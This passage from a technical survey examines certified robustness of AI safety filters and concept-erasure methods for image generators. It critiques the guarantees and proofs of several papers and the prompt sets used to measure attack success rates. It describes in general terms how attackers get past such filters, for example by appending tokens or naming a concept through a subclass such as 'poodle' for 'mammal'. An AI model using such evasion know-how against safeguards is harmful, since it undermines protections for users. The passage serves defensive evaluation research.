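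*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) uses other kinds of noise to cover other edits, with separate radii for swapping synonyms and for reordering, inserting and deleting words. Its average certified accuracy was 81.7% on ordinary classification tasks with news articles and reviews. It focuses on edits to individual words and does not certify against paraphrases of whole sentences.

Some guarantees also depend on an assumption about the attack. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence for language models, randomly changes characters in the prompt and takes a vote over the model's responses. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) derives a probability that this defence succeeds, assuming the attacker's added text rarely works once at least k of its characters have changed. Researchers can estimate how fragile known attacks are, but a new attack may be less fragile.

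### Text and pictures together

A caption and a picture can each be harmless but become hateful together. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) certify a classifier, LLaVA-Guard, that judges the two together. They make 10,000 noisy copies of a caption and picture by replacing some of the text's tokens with random ones and adding random noise to the pixels, then measure the share p that the classifier calls unsafe.

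Their theorem gives a lower limit on this share after an attacker has changed up to d tokens and also altered the picture by up to a distance ε. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. To find the limit, the researchers consider every possible classifier that would flag the same share p of the original noisy copies. The worst one puts its flags on exactly those copies that the attacker's change makes relatively least likely. When only the picture changes, the worst share is

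Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ),

where σ is the strength of the pixel noise and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The general theorem handles both kinds of change at once. Certifying text and picture separately and then combining the two radii would be a mistake, because an attacker could stay within both and still change the joint label.

The smoothed classifier labels an input unsafe if the share exceeds a threshold τ, which the researchers set at 0.000046 instead of the usual one half. The certified radius for the picture alone is σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). If σ is 1 and the classifier flags half of the noisy copies, the radius is 3.91, compared with zero at a threshold of one half.

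Most of the radius therefore comes from setting a low threshold, which risks more false alarms. At the paper's 99% confidence level, four flagged copies out of 10,000 are enough to put an input over the threshold. This is similar to erase-and-check, which needs only one flag. Delattre and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing makes the classifier less accurate on unaltered inputs, mainly because of the noise in the text.

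The researchers tested the method on hateful memes whose text and picture LLaVA-Guard classified as safe separately but unsafe together. For attacks that append tokens, the average certified picture radius was 3.76 with one appended token, and the average text radius was 3.07 tokens. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 3.76 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour picture alters each value by about 0.01. For attacks that may edit any token, the average text radius fell to 0.33 tokens because, the researchers explain, one or two edits often make an unsafe prompt safe.

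These averages somewhat overstate the method's performance because they cover only 100 of the 400 examples the researchers had collected, all of them examples for which the hybrid method or one of the single-input methods could certify something. With three appended tokens and a picture change of 0.5, the hybrid method certified at most 38% of examples, and with five or more appended tokens it certified almost none.

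Certification took about 500 seconds per input on an H100, a high-end graphics processor. At that speed, certifying OpenAI's 4 billion images a week would require about 3.3 million H100s running continuously. A quicker version took 44 seconds but gave smaller radii.

A text-to-image service could use such a classifier on pictures that users upload with editing instructions. The certificate is useful there because an attacker can make small changes to an uploaded file. It is less useful for pictures the model generates, because changing the prompt usually produces a completely different picture, far outside a radius of 3.76.

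### Stable labels can be wrong

A certificate shows that a label stays the same when the input changes a little, but not that the label is correct. If a classifier wrongly labels a pornographic picture safe, and does the same for nearly all noisy copies of it, randomised smoothing will certify the wrong label with a large radius.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, showed this for image classifiers. They altered pictures so that a smoothed classifier mislabelled them but still issued certificates. The certificates were true, because all the pictures within the stated radius got the same wrong label. On a standard set of small photographs, the average radius at one noise setting was 0.65 for the mislabelled pictures and 0.47 for ordinary ones. On a set of larger photographs, the mislabelled pictures had the smaller average radius at two of three noise settings.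 The radius therefore does not reliably indicate whether a label is correct.

Systems that produce text or pictures add another source of error, because a judge must first label their output. Seferis and colleagues studied models that answer questions about pictures. They add noise to the picture, leave the question unchanged, and have a second model label each answer as harmful or harmless. If the judge errs at rate e in both directions, and labels a share q of the answers harmless, the true harmless share is

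p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e).

If the judge has an error rate of 5% and labels 90% of answers harmless, the true share of harmless answers is about 94%. This formula assumes that the judge errs at the same rate on harmful and harmless answers. If the judge always overlooks one kind of harm, and a particular input leads only to that kind, the judge labels every answer harmless and the formula gives a true share of 106%, which is impossible. A judge's average error rate is therefore weak evidence of whether it can support a certificate for one particular input. The paper's guarantee also covers only changes to the picture, and the researchers leave noise on characters and words for later work.

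### How often typos change the picture

A certified radius is how far an input can move before its label might change. ProTIP, the verification method from the survey by Zhang and colleagues, instead estimates how often small random changes to a prompt alter the pictures.

*ProTIP* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) starts from a photo caption and misspells about 10% of its words by adding, dropping, swapping or replacing letters at random. It keeps a misspelled variant only if CLIP's text encoder rates it close enough in meaning to the original. Stable Diffusion then draws several pictures from the original and several from the variant, and each picture gets a CLIP score for how well it matches the original caption. If a statistical test finds that the variant's pictures score lower, ProTIP counts the output as changed.

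Generating images is slow, so ProTIP tests each variant of a prompt in up to five stages and stops as soon as the result is clear. Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave unchanged output for 347 of 400 variants of one prompt, and ProTIP reached this result at the first stage for 246 of them.

The share of unchanged variants in the sample is an estimate of R, the probability that a random variant leaves the output unchanged. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, limits the error of such an estimate if the sample size is fixed in advance. ProTIP uses a wider margin that stays valid when the software looks at the results after every variant and decides whether to go on. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate after n variants is within

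√[(0.6 · ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/δ)/1.8) / n]

of R. The software stops and reports a pass when the estimate minus this margin reaches a target such as 0.8. If it runs out of variants first, it reports a fail.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached the target of 0.8 for one prompt after 70 to 100 variants, and failed when they misspelled 20% of the words. In another demonstration it passed after 78 variants. These counts are too low to meet the target under the formula. At 95% confidence the margin after 78 variants is about 0.27, so even if all 78 were unchanged, the test would prove only that R is at least 0.73. Proving 0.8 takes at least 146 variants, all of them unchanged. The researchers also tested 1,000 variants per prompt as a check. Those estimates are better evidence than the early passes because their ordinary Hoeffding margin is only about 0.04.

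Even a correct pass from ProTIP covers only one caption and one way of making typos at random, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker who searches for the worst variant. The test also measures only whether the output matches the caption less well. If a typo led to nude figures in a picture that still matched the caption equally well, ProTIP would count the output as unchanged.

A developer could keep the sampling and the margin but count unsafe pictures instead of changed ones. This would give an upper limit on how often random typos in a given prompt lead to pictures that a judge calls unsafe. The limit would apply to the whole population of such typos, including those not sampled, but not to other changes to the prompt.

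### Setting a filter's false-alarm rate

Many safeguards compute a risk score and block anything above a threshold. Conformal calibration chooses the threshold by ranking new scores among those of examples the developer has set aside.

*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a detector that works while the picture is forming. At each denoising step, many text-to-image models run their network twice, with and without the user's prompt, and use the difference to steer the picture. The detector measures this difference inside the network at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, reduces it to a few summary statistics and computes a risk score. If the score is too high, generation stops after step 15. The researchers train a separate detector for each image model and type of content, using 144 examples of the unwanted concept and 256 safe ones.

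They then compute the scores s₁, …, s₂₀₀ of another 200 safe prompts. For a new prompt with score s, they calculate

(1 + the number of sᵢ that are at least s) / 201

and stop the generation if the result is at most 0.075. In other words, the detector stops a prompt if no more than 14 of the 200 safe prompts score as high.

The guarantee follows from symmetry. If the new prompt is safe and comes from the same source as the other 200, so that any order of the 201 prompts is equally likely, then its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 201, leaving ties aside. The detector stops it only if the rank is among the top 15, which has a probability of 15/201, or about 7.5%. This holds however bad the detector is, even if it assigns scores at random.

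Conformal calibration limits the rate of false alarms, but only for safe prompts from the same source as the calibration set. The limit applies to the average rate over possible calibration sets, so the rate for one particular set can be higher. Conformal calibration does not limit the rate of missed unsafe prompts.

Li and colleagues used ordinary testing to measure how many unsafe prompts the detector missed. Across five image models and eight collections of unsafe prompts, it caught between 78.35% and 100%. For these tests they set the threshold so that the detector stopped at most 15 of 300 safe test prompts, instead of using the conformal threshold. This makes comparison with other detectors fair, but it means that the detection rates and the guarantee apply to different thresholds.

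Their measurements also cast doubt on the assumption that the calibration and test prompts came from the same source. With the conformal threshold, the full detector stopped 4.2% of safe test prompts on average, which is within the 7.5% limit. Simpler detectors that used only step 5, 10 or 15 stopped 15.9%, 13.5% and 10.4%, respectively. If the researchers calibrated these detectors to the same limit, chance is unlikely to explain the excess, and a weak score cannot explain it, because the guarantee holds for any score. The calibration and test prompts probably differed in kind.

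Safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones are harder for the detector. After the researchers adapted it with 200 such prompts, its false-alarm rate on 1,600 prompts of this kind was 5.27% with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.25% with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

A developer could instead calibrate the method on unsafe prompts, which would limit the rate at which it misses them. But that limit would hold only for new unsafe prompts from the same source as the calibration prompts, which excludes those an attacker finds by searching for low scores.

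### The guarantees compared

None of these methods guarantees that a picture is safe. The table omits theorems about erased concepts, which concern changes inside the image model.

| Method | Inputs covered | Main assumptions | What the method guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check (Kumar and colleagues) | A harmful request plus up to d added tokens | The filter flags the request without the additions | A label: the system rejects the prompt |
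| Smoothing by hiding tokens (Cheng and colleagues, with the corrected criterion) | One prompt with up to R replaced tokens | The winning label's share of the vote exceeds 3/2 − P₀ | A label: the majority verdict stays the same, right or wrong |
| SmoothLLM (*Towards Realistic Guarantees*) | A harmful request plus an attacker's added text | The added text rarely works after k of its characters change | A probability that the vote defeats the attack on a language model |
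| Hybrid smoothing (Delattre and colleagues) | One text and picture, with up to d changed tokens and a picture change of up to ε | The classifier flags enough of the noisy copies | A label: the pair stays "unsafe" |
| ProTIP (Zhang, Tang and colleagues) | Random typos in one prompt | The variants are a random sample, and the statistical test detects changes correctly | A minimum share of typos that leave the pictures' match with the caption unchanged |
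| Conformal calibration (Li and colleagues) | Safe prompts from the same source as the calibration set | Any order of the calibration prompts and the new prompt is equally likely | A label: a maximum average rate of false alarms |

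## Proofs that a concept has been removed

A proof that concept erasure works has to trace how a change to the prompt or the weights affects the finished picture, and verification tools cannot yet do that for a network as large as Stable Diffusion. Two papers from 2025 instead derive guarantees from assumptions about the model. Nobody has shown that these assumptions hold for a real image model, and some fail in known cases.

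### The completeness theorem of Semantic Surgery

Semantic Surgery, the method of Xiong and colleagues, subtracts an unwanted concept from the prompt's embedding before denoising starts. The paper's definition of completeness, which covers only one edited prompt, is in symbols

E[1(C_erase ⊆ Concepts(I))] ≤ ε_safe,

where I is a picture made from the edited embedding, Concepts(I) is the set of concepts visible in it, and C_erase is the list of concepts to remove. The function 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all the pictures the model might draw. With one concept on the list, the left-hand side is simply the probability that the concept appears. Call this probability g(e) for an embedding e.

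Let Δe be the embedding of the concept's name minus the embedding of an empty prompt. The software first computes α, the cosine of the angle between the prompt's embedding and Δe, which is larger the more closely the two directions agree. It then estimates how strongly the concept is present:

ρ̂ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α − β)/γ)).

The estimate is close to 1 when α is well above the threshold β and close to 0 when α is well below it. The constant γ sets how sharp the transition is. For nudity, the researchers used β = −0.06 and γ = 0.02. The edited embedding is e′ = e − ρ̂Δe.

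One of the theorem's three assumptions is separability, which means that, with probability at least 1 − δ_sep, a prompt that contains the concept has an α of at least β + ε and a prompt that does not has an α of at most β − ε. When these bounds hold and γ is small enough compared with the margin ε, the estimate ρ̂ is within δ_err of the true value ρ, which is 1 or 0. For example, with γ = 0.02, an error of at most 0.01 requires a margin of at least 0.02 × ln 99, or about 0.092.

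Another assumption is that subtraction nearly works. Let e* be the embedding of the same prompt with the concept taken out. Xiong and colleagues assume that subtracting the correct amount gets within a distance ξ of it:

‖(e − ρΔe) − e*‖ ≤ ξ.

The last assumption is that the probability of drawing the concept changes at a bounded rate λ as the embedding moves:

|g(e₁) − g(e₂)| ≤ λ‖e₁ − e₂‖.

The proof asks how far the edited embedding e′ can be from the ideal one, e*. Adding and subtracting ρΔe splits the difference into two parts:

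e′ − e* = [(e − ρΔe) − e*] + (ρ − ρ̂)Δe.

The part in square brackets has a length of at most ξ, and the other part has a length of at most δ_err‖Δe‖. A sum of two vectors is never longer than their lengths added together, so

‖e′ − e*‖ ≤ ξ + δ_err‖Δe‖.

By the assumption about λ, g(e′) and g(e*) therefore differ by at most λ times this distance. Xiong and colleagues then set g(e*) to zero, on the grounds that e* does not contain the concept. The result is

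g(e′) ≤ λ(ξ + δ_err‖Δe‖).

They add a term on the order of δ_sep for prompts whose estimate is wrong. The algebra is correct, so the value of the theorem depends on its premises.

### Prompts that the estimate gets wrong

To test separability, Xiong and colleagues wrote software that assembles prompts from lists of objects, scenes and styles. For each concept, it produced 100 prompts that named the concept, 100 that used a synonym or close variant, and 100 that named something else, such as a lamp instead of a chair. Their plots for "chair", "nude", "Van Gogh" and "red" show clearly lower cosines for the third group. The researchers describe δ_sep as very small but give no figure for it or the margin. Even if all 100 prompts in a group fell on the right side of the threshold, the true error rate could be as high as 3% at 95% confidence, and that limit would apply only to prompts from the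 same software.

The term δ_sep is also a proportion of prompts drawn at random. For any single prompt, the estimate is either good or bad. If it is bad, the software may subtract nothing, leaving the concept as likely to appear as in the unprotected model. The full bound therefore makes sense only as an average over many prompts, and it does not limit an attacker who looks for prompts that the estimate gets wrong. Xiong and colleagues found success rates of 1.05% and 0% in their own attack tests, but Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, later judged the method "mostly vulnerable to adversarial attacks".

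Ordinary wording can also make the estimate fail. Dai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery*, tested prompts that name a concept only through a member of its class. If the concept to erase is "mammal", the prompt "a poodle running in the park" does not contain the word, and the similarity test can miss it. On a benchmark with 11 categories of such prompts, Semantic Surgery had an average evasion score of 29.54 (lower is better), compared with 91.65 for the unprotected model and 81 to 84 for six methods that alter the model's weights. Still, a score near 30 does not suggest that the estimate fails only rarely.

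Other erasure methods have similar trouble with descriptions. In the benchmark *EMMA* (2025), a method called MACE scored 98.6 at erasing objects when the prompt named the object, but only 70.5 when the prompt described it at length.

### Constants that nobody has measured

Xiong and colleagues cite their method's success as evidence that ξ is small. After erasure, simple prompts that named an object still produced it only 1.5% of the time. This reasoning is circular if the theorem is supposed to explain why the method works. The result is also weak evidence about distance from e*, because replacing every embedding with random numbers would also remove the object without bringing the embeddings close to e*.

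ξ is awkward to measure directly because the distance compares two embeddings position by position. Taking "red" out of "a red car" moves "car" forward by one place, so the distance could be large even if the edit had removed the colour perfectly. Saha and colleagues also use a linear edit, but caution that this does not imply the model represents concepts linearly everywhere. Xiong and colleagues accept that their method depends on a nearly linear text encoder, and expect it to work less well on abstract or metaphorical ideas such as "a feeling of nostalgia".

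The rate λ matters most. With the invented values ‖Δe‖ = 10, δ_err = 0.01 and ξ = 0.05, the distance between the edited and the ideal embedding is at most 0.05 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.15.

| λ | Upper limit on the probability that the concept appears |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1.5 |

A limit of 1.5% would be useful. A limit of 1.5 is meaningless, because no probability exceeds 1.

With these numbers, 0.1 is almost the smallest value λ can have. If the original prompt always produces the concept and the concept-free prompt never does, the probability has to rise from 0 to 1 between their embeddings, which are at most ‖Δe‖ + ξ = 10.05 apart. λ must therefore be at least 1/10.05, or 0.0995, and a λ of 0.1 means that the probability rises at an almost constant rate. If the whole rise takes place within a tenth of the distance, λ is about 1, and if it takes place within a hundredth,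 λ is about 10 and there is no longer any guarantee.

A developer could estimate λ by generating many pictures from each of two embeddings and dividing the difference in how often the concept appears by the distance between the embeddings. But each measurement gives only a lower limit on λ, since the probability may change faster between other embeddings. A proof needs an upper limit that holds everywhere the argument uses it, and finding one would again require a tool that can analyse the whole model.

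### When a clean prompt still produces the concept

The last step of the proof, which sets g(e*) to zero, conflicts with an example in the same paper. Xiong and colleagues used the prompt "a road" while trying to erase trees. The prompt does not mention trees, so the method had nothing to subtract, but trees still appeared in the picture because the model has learned to associate them with roads. The researchers call this latent concept persistence. Under the theorem, the edit counts as virtually perfect because the prompt was already free of the concept.

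The bound that does follow from the three assumptions is

g(e′) ≤ g(e*) + λ(ξ + δ_err‖Δe‖).

If "a road" produced trees in 60% of pictures (another invented figure), the limit in the favourable case above would be 61.5% instead of 1.5%. For nudity, g(e*) is the rate at which the concept-free version of a prompt produces nude pictures, and the only way to find it is to generate pictures and check them for nudity.

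Semantic Surgery's optional feedback loop is meant for this problem. Under a separate theorem, the loop's second, stronger edit reduces the risk if the subtraction points in roughly the right direction and is not too large. Xiong and colleagues measure none of the constants needed to tell whether a given edit is small enough. Their proof also compares the final risk with the unedited prompt's risk, whereas in the main text they claim a reduction from the risk that remains after the first edit. These two starting risks are the same for "a road", which the first edit leaves unchanged, but they can differ for other prompts. In the appendix, Xiong and colleagues describe the main text's version as heuristic.

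Xiong and colleagues also present a robustness theorem as a guarantee of resistance to paraphrase. They try to prove that a small change to the prompt's embedding leads to a proportionally small change in the edited embedding. A program that never edits anything also has this property, though it removes nothing. Semantic Surgery lacks the property where ρ̂ is 0.5, because it leaves the prompt's embedding unchanged below that value and subtracts half of Δe as soon as ρ̂ reaches it. Xiong and colleagues mention such jumps in the proof but assume that they don't occur.

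### What the theorem adds to the nudity counts

Xiong and colleagues tested nudity removal on the 4,703 prompts of I2P, using the program NudeNet to detect nudity. They counted 751 detections for the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, 515 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, which its developers trained on filtered data, and 1 for Semantic Surgery.

These are counts of body parts, so one picture can contribute several. Armpits, bellies and feet account for 387 of the original model's 751 detections, and female breasts for 267. Filtering the training data halved detections of female breasts to 133, but detections of bellies only fell from 172 to 159.

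Most of the improvement came from the subtraction. With the feedback loop switched off, Semantic Surgery had 47 detections. Dai and colleagues later repeated this test and counted 46, which is good evidence that the figure is reproducible. The completeness theorem covers only the version without the loop, since the loop is not part of the proof.

The drop from 47 to 1 is harder to interpret because NudeNet both decides which pictures the loop makes again and does the final count, with the same example threshold of 0.6. A nude figure that NudeNet misses therefore stays in the picture and isn't counted. Xiong and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests on objects by using a different detector to judge the results. There the loop cut the failure rate from 4.0% to 1.5% for simple prompts and from 6.4% to 2.0% for paraphrases. This improvement of about threefold is much smaller than the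 47-fold drop for nudity, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

Without values for λ, ξ and δ_err, the theorem cannot be used to predict the number of detections, and it would have been compatible with 400 as well as with 1. It also concerns a single concept, whereas the nudity test removed "nude", "naked", "sexual" and "erotic" together. One possible explanation for the low count, based on the theorem, is that the estimate was right for nearly all of these prompts and subtraction left little of the concept behind. The counts are evidence only about the 4,703 prompts, one model and one judge used in the test.

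The counts and the theorem do not apply when someone runs an open model on their own computer and leaves out the edit. Semantic Surgery does not change the weights, so the model can still generate everything it could before. Even when a developer has changed the weights, the concept may be recoverable by means other than the prompt. *When Are Concepts Erased from Diffusion Models?* (Lu et al., 2025), for example, audits erased models by supplying visual context and altering the denoising process.

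### Zero mutual information

Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, aim for a more sweeping guarantee. Let C be 1 if a prompt contains the concept and 0 if it does not, and let X be the resulting picture. The mutual information I(C;X) measures how much the picture reveals about C. It is zero exactly when

P(X | C = 1) = P(X | C = 0),

that is, when prompts with the concept lead to the same distribution of pictures as prompts without it. To approach this, their method, SCORE, trains a second network, the discriminator, to guess C from the picture, and adjusts the image model until the discriminator can do no better than chance.

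According to one of their theorems, once I(C;X) is zero, the concept cannot return in combination with any independent concept C′, that is, I(C;X | C′) = 0. A small example shows that this is false. Suppose a model draws only two pictures, one nude and one clothed, and the four kinds of prompt below are equally common.

| Prompt asks for nudity | Prompt asks for an oil painting | Picture |
|---|---|---|
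| No | No | Clothed |
| No | Yes | Nude |
| Yes | No | Nude |
| Yes | Yes | Clothed |

Half of the prompts for nudity produce a nude picture, and so do half of the other prompts. The picture therefore gives no information about whether the user asked for nudity, and I(C;X) is zero. But a user who asks for nudity and not for an oil painting always gets a nude picture. In the published proof, Fu and colleagues assert that C gives no further information about X once C′ is known, but this is what they needed to prove. They remark that the concepts must be "disentangled", but the theorem requires only that they be independent, as they are in this example.

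The same table is a counterexample to their theorem that removing each of several concepts separately also removes them jointly. The two requests together completely determine the picture, even though the picture gives no information about either request alone.

Even a correct theorem of this kind would prove only independence, which implies that prompts asking for nudity produce it no more often, on average, than other prompts. The model could still produce nudity, since a model that returned a nude picture for every prompt would have zero mutual information.

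Independence on average does not rule out a successful attack. In a lemma, Fu and colleagues extend independence to any adversarial prompts, arguing that the pictures still come from the same distribution P(X | C). But that distribution averages over all prompts with a given C, and an attacker can use a single prompt. Suppose that, among prompts that contain the concept and also among those that do not, one in 1,000 always produces a nude picture and the rest never do. Independence can still hold, but an attacker who finds one of those prompts will always succeed.

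A further theorem limits an attacker's chance of "extracting" the concept, and this limit shrinks as the attacker sends more prompts. The proof concerns working out C from the pictures. But an attacker who wrote the prompt already knows C and wants a picture, and more attempts normally improve the chance of getting one.

### Whether anyone could check for independence

Fu and colleagues propose to use the discriminator's error rate. If e is the error rate of the best possible discriminator, their theorem gives

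I(C;X) ≤ ln(1/(1 − 2e)).

This limit increases with e when it should decrease. A discriminator with e = 0 is always right, so the picture reveals C completely, but the formula limits the leakage to ln 1 = 0. As e approaches 0.5, which is pure guessing, the limit grows towards infinity. If both kinds of prompt are equally common, a standard inequality limits the leakage to 1 − 2e bits, which falls to zero as e approaches 0.5, as intended.

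The repaired limit still depends on the best possible discriminator, which nobody has. A trained discriminator that does no better than chance may just be a poor one. Fu and colleagues cite a result from learning theory to connect its error rate with that of the best discriminator, but results of that type connect a discriminator's error on a sample with its error on new pictures from the same source, so they do not rule out a better discriminator. A discriminator that beats chance can therefore disprove independence, but failing to train one does not prove it.

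A discriminator can also succeed for harmless reasons. Suppose a safe model answers a request for a nude woman on a beach with a clothed woman on a beach. If the prompts without the concept are mostly about landscapes and buildings, the discriminator can guess C by looking for people. With those prompts, exact independence would require the model to stop drawing the woman or to add people to its landscapes. A fairer test would pair each prompt with a copy that differs only in the concept.

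Fu and colleagues acknowledge that training rarely achieves exact independence. In their tests, a separate detector still recognised the erased concept at a rate of 0.4%, and 2.3% of adversarial rephrasings succeeded against their method, compared with 25.7% against MACE. They write that robustness is "not absolute" and that unusual paraphrases or composite prompts may still bring back traces of a concept, although their theorem about combinations was meant to rule this out for composite prompts.

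They also define a weaker, more practical goal. A model is ε-independent if the total variation between its distributions of pictures for prompts with and without the concept is at most ε. By the definition of total variation, prompts with the concept then produce unsafe pictures at a rate at most ε higher than prompts without it. This is a population claim, and a developer could test the bound on unsafe pictures by sampling prompts of both kinds and having a judge label the results.

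### The case for such theorems

Both groups see their theory as more than a source of guarantees. Fu and colleagues credit SCORE's results partly to its aim of minimising mutual information, which is why the method trains against a discriminator. When they removed that part of the training, the detector recognised erased objects 8.1% of the time, up from 0.4%. This result supports the design whether or not the proofs hold.

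Xiong and colleagues also use separability to explain why the threshold β needs careful calibration for each task. In their tests, performance did depend heavily on β, and very little on γ. The software acts only when an estimate reaches a set minimum. When they raised that minimum from 0.5 to 0.95 with the feedback loop off, the failure rate on paraphrased prompts rose from 6.4% to 24.2%. They do not present the method as infallible, and they warn that erasure tools can create a false sense of security.

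The completeness theorem also gives developers four things to measure: how often the estimate is wrong on prompts from real users, how far the edited embedding is from that of a concept-free prompt, how quickly the probability changes between nearby embeddings, and how often concept-free prompts produce the concept anyway. Publishing these measurements would not prove that the concept has been removed, but it would help other researchers see where the method is likely to fail.

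Dai and colleagues found one such place in the step that decides what to subtract. They kept the subtraction but replaced that step with one that uses a dictionary of word relationships, which records, for example, that a poodle is a kind of mammal. That change alone lowered the average evasion score from 29.54 to 12.19. A second module, which adjusts the embedding during denoising, lowered it only to 29.40 when they used it without the new step.

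## Choosing the scenarios to test

No proof covers every prompt for a useful image model, so developers have to rely on tests. These tests cover only the scenarios that somebody chose, and changing the prompts can make the same model's measured attack success rate many times higher or lower. Before running any attack, testers therefore need to decide which goals, attackers, languages and models their result should describe.

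### The population behind a success rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of something larger, much as a poll of 1,000 voters estimates a party's support in a whole country. A poll is of little use until the pollster names the country. For attacks, the researchers define the population with a probabilistic threat model,

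M = (s, 𝒟, 𝒞).

The success criterion s is a rule that assigns 1 to an output that counts as a success for the attacker's goal, and 0 to any other output. The goal distribution 𝒟 gives the probability of each goal an attacker might have. The conditions 𝒞 cover what attackers know, what they can access and what they can spend. With one attempt per goal, the test tries to estimate

α = Pr[s(Y; P) = 1],

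where P is a goal drawn at random from 𝒟, and Y is the picture that the system returns to the attacker under the conditions 𝒞. In practice testers use a list of prompts in place of 𝒟 and a judge in place of s, and the judge's mistakes distort the estimate further.

In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show the problem with leaving 𝒟 unspecified. They added two image checkers to Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and generated two images for each prompt. With LAION's pornography detector, 17.2% of prompts for explicit pornography and 67.0% of prompts for bloody scenes still succeeded. With Q16, the rates were 83.4% and 18.0%.

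If nine in ten test prompts ask for pornography and the rest for blood, the overall success rate is 22.2% with the LAION detector and 76.9% with Q16. If nine in ten ask for blood and the rest for pornography, the rates are 62.0% and 24.5%. Changing only the mix of prompts reverses which checker does better. Readers therefore can't interpret a success rate of 22% unless the tester also states the mix.

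Vague test conditions can make results just as misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined an experiment by Huang and colleagues on the language model Llama 2, in which a new attack succeeded for 89% of goals and an older one for 31%. The new attack had 392 attempts at each goal, while the older one ran its own search and then had a single attempt. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁹²). The two rates measure different things, so they do not show that the new attack is better.

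The goals must also be ones the rules forbid. Chu and colleagues tested language models with 160 supposedly prohibited requests, and the models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in the political category and found that complying with only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were harmless.

A tester who is only looking for an unsafe picture, to refute the claim that a model blocks every unsafe prompt, doesn't need a goal distribution. Chouldechova and colleagues accept such searches as existence proofs. Their objections apply when someone turns the findings into a rate and compares it with another rate.

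For ordinary use, a developer can take 𝒟 from a log of real prompts. Nobody has a log of what all attackers want, so the tester has to choose and state the weights in an attack test. Publishing a separate rate for each category lets readers apply other weights.

### How researchers built the main prompt sets

Most testers use a published set of prompts, and so accept the mixture its makers collected. The prompts in I2P come from Lexica, a website where people share pictures with the prompts behind them. For *T2ISafety*, Li, Shi and colleagues drew on five public collections of prompts for image and video generators and had language models vote on each prompt's category. Zhang and colleagues derived their categories from the usage policies of seven companies and platforms, then gathered prompts to match. For *JailbreakDiffBench*, Jin, Weng and colleagues combined seven sources and had people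 check the labels.

| Prompt set | Size | How its makers selected the prompts | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 4,703 prompts in 7 categories | Searches on Lexica | No categories for copyright or politics, no optimised attacks |
| T2ISafety | About 70,000 prompts in 12 tasks and 44 categories | Votes by language models | Self-harm is not one of the 12 tasks, no optimised attacks |
| T2I-RiskyPrompt | 6,432 prompts in 6 categories and 14 subcategories | Only prompts that produced the intended harm in trial pictures | No separate categories for hate, harassment or self-harm |
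| JailbreakDiffBench | 3,750 unsafe, 2,000 attack and 10,000 harmless prompts | Human checks of the labels | No separate category for self-harm, and ready-made attack prompts from only one method |

Labels are a weak point of I2P. When Jin and colleagues had all of its prompts relabeled, the human annotators classed 36.3% as safe or irrelevant and 35.1% as requests for copyrighted material. They labeled only 2.6% as sexual, compared with 17.7% under the original labels. A prompt that reads as harmless can still produce an unsafe image, so some of the 36.3% may belong in a test. But a success rate for "sexual content" on I2P is measured mostly on prompts that these annotators did not label sexual.

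T2I-RiskyPrompt has cleaner labels, at the price of a selection effect. Zhang and colleagues started with 12,251 prompts, had GPT-4o polish the wording, and ran the results through Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. They kept only prompts whose pictures showed the intended harm, which raises the success rate by design. Of the eight models they then tested, Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest average rate, 92.3%. They conclude that more capable models carry greater risks. The selection explains part of that result, but HiDream, which played no part in it, also reached 90.3%, compared with 79.0% for the much older Stable Diffusion 1.4. (Prompts that work on two modern models may of course suit other modern models too.)

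The polishing made the prompts easier for a language model to predict. Zhang and colleagues count this as an advantage because it makes the intended harm clearer, but it is a drawback when estimating what happens with real users, who often write untidily.

Zhang and colleagues' results also show why an average over categories can mislead. The model PixArt-alpha produced the intended harm for only 20.8% of prompts for explicit pornography, but 91.2% of prompts for bloody scenes. The researchers suspect its developers suppressed pornography and neglected the other categories.

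In JailbreakDiffBench, a prompt's category correlates with its source. Online platforms such as Discord and Reddit supplied 224 of the 230 harassment prompts but none of the 521 sexual ones. The SneakyPrompt collection supplied 183 of the sexual prompts. If a filter does better on one of these categories, the cause may be the style of the source rather than the subject. Jin and colleagues ran their attack tests on a smaller set of 400 prompts, which left out copyright because annotators could not reliably verify the results.

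Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) pooled eight prompt sets with 119,561 prompts and had GPT-4o mini sort them into one list of harms in *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI*. About 49% of the prompts concerned sexual content, and no other harm exceeded 7.72%. The 49% mostly reflects a single collection of sexual prompts, which makes up 47% of the pool. The shortage of prompts about discrimination, misinformation and crime is still a problem, because few other public sets can supply them.

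Only 1.6% of the pooled prompts were in a language other than English. The language detector labeled two prompts as Arabic, none as Chinese, and 636 as Swahili. That is more than twice as many as it labeled French, so it may have mislabeled some garbled English as Swahili.

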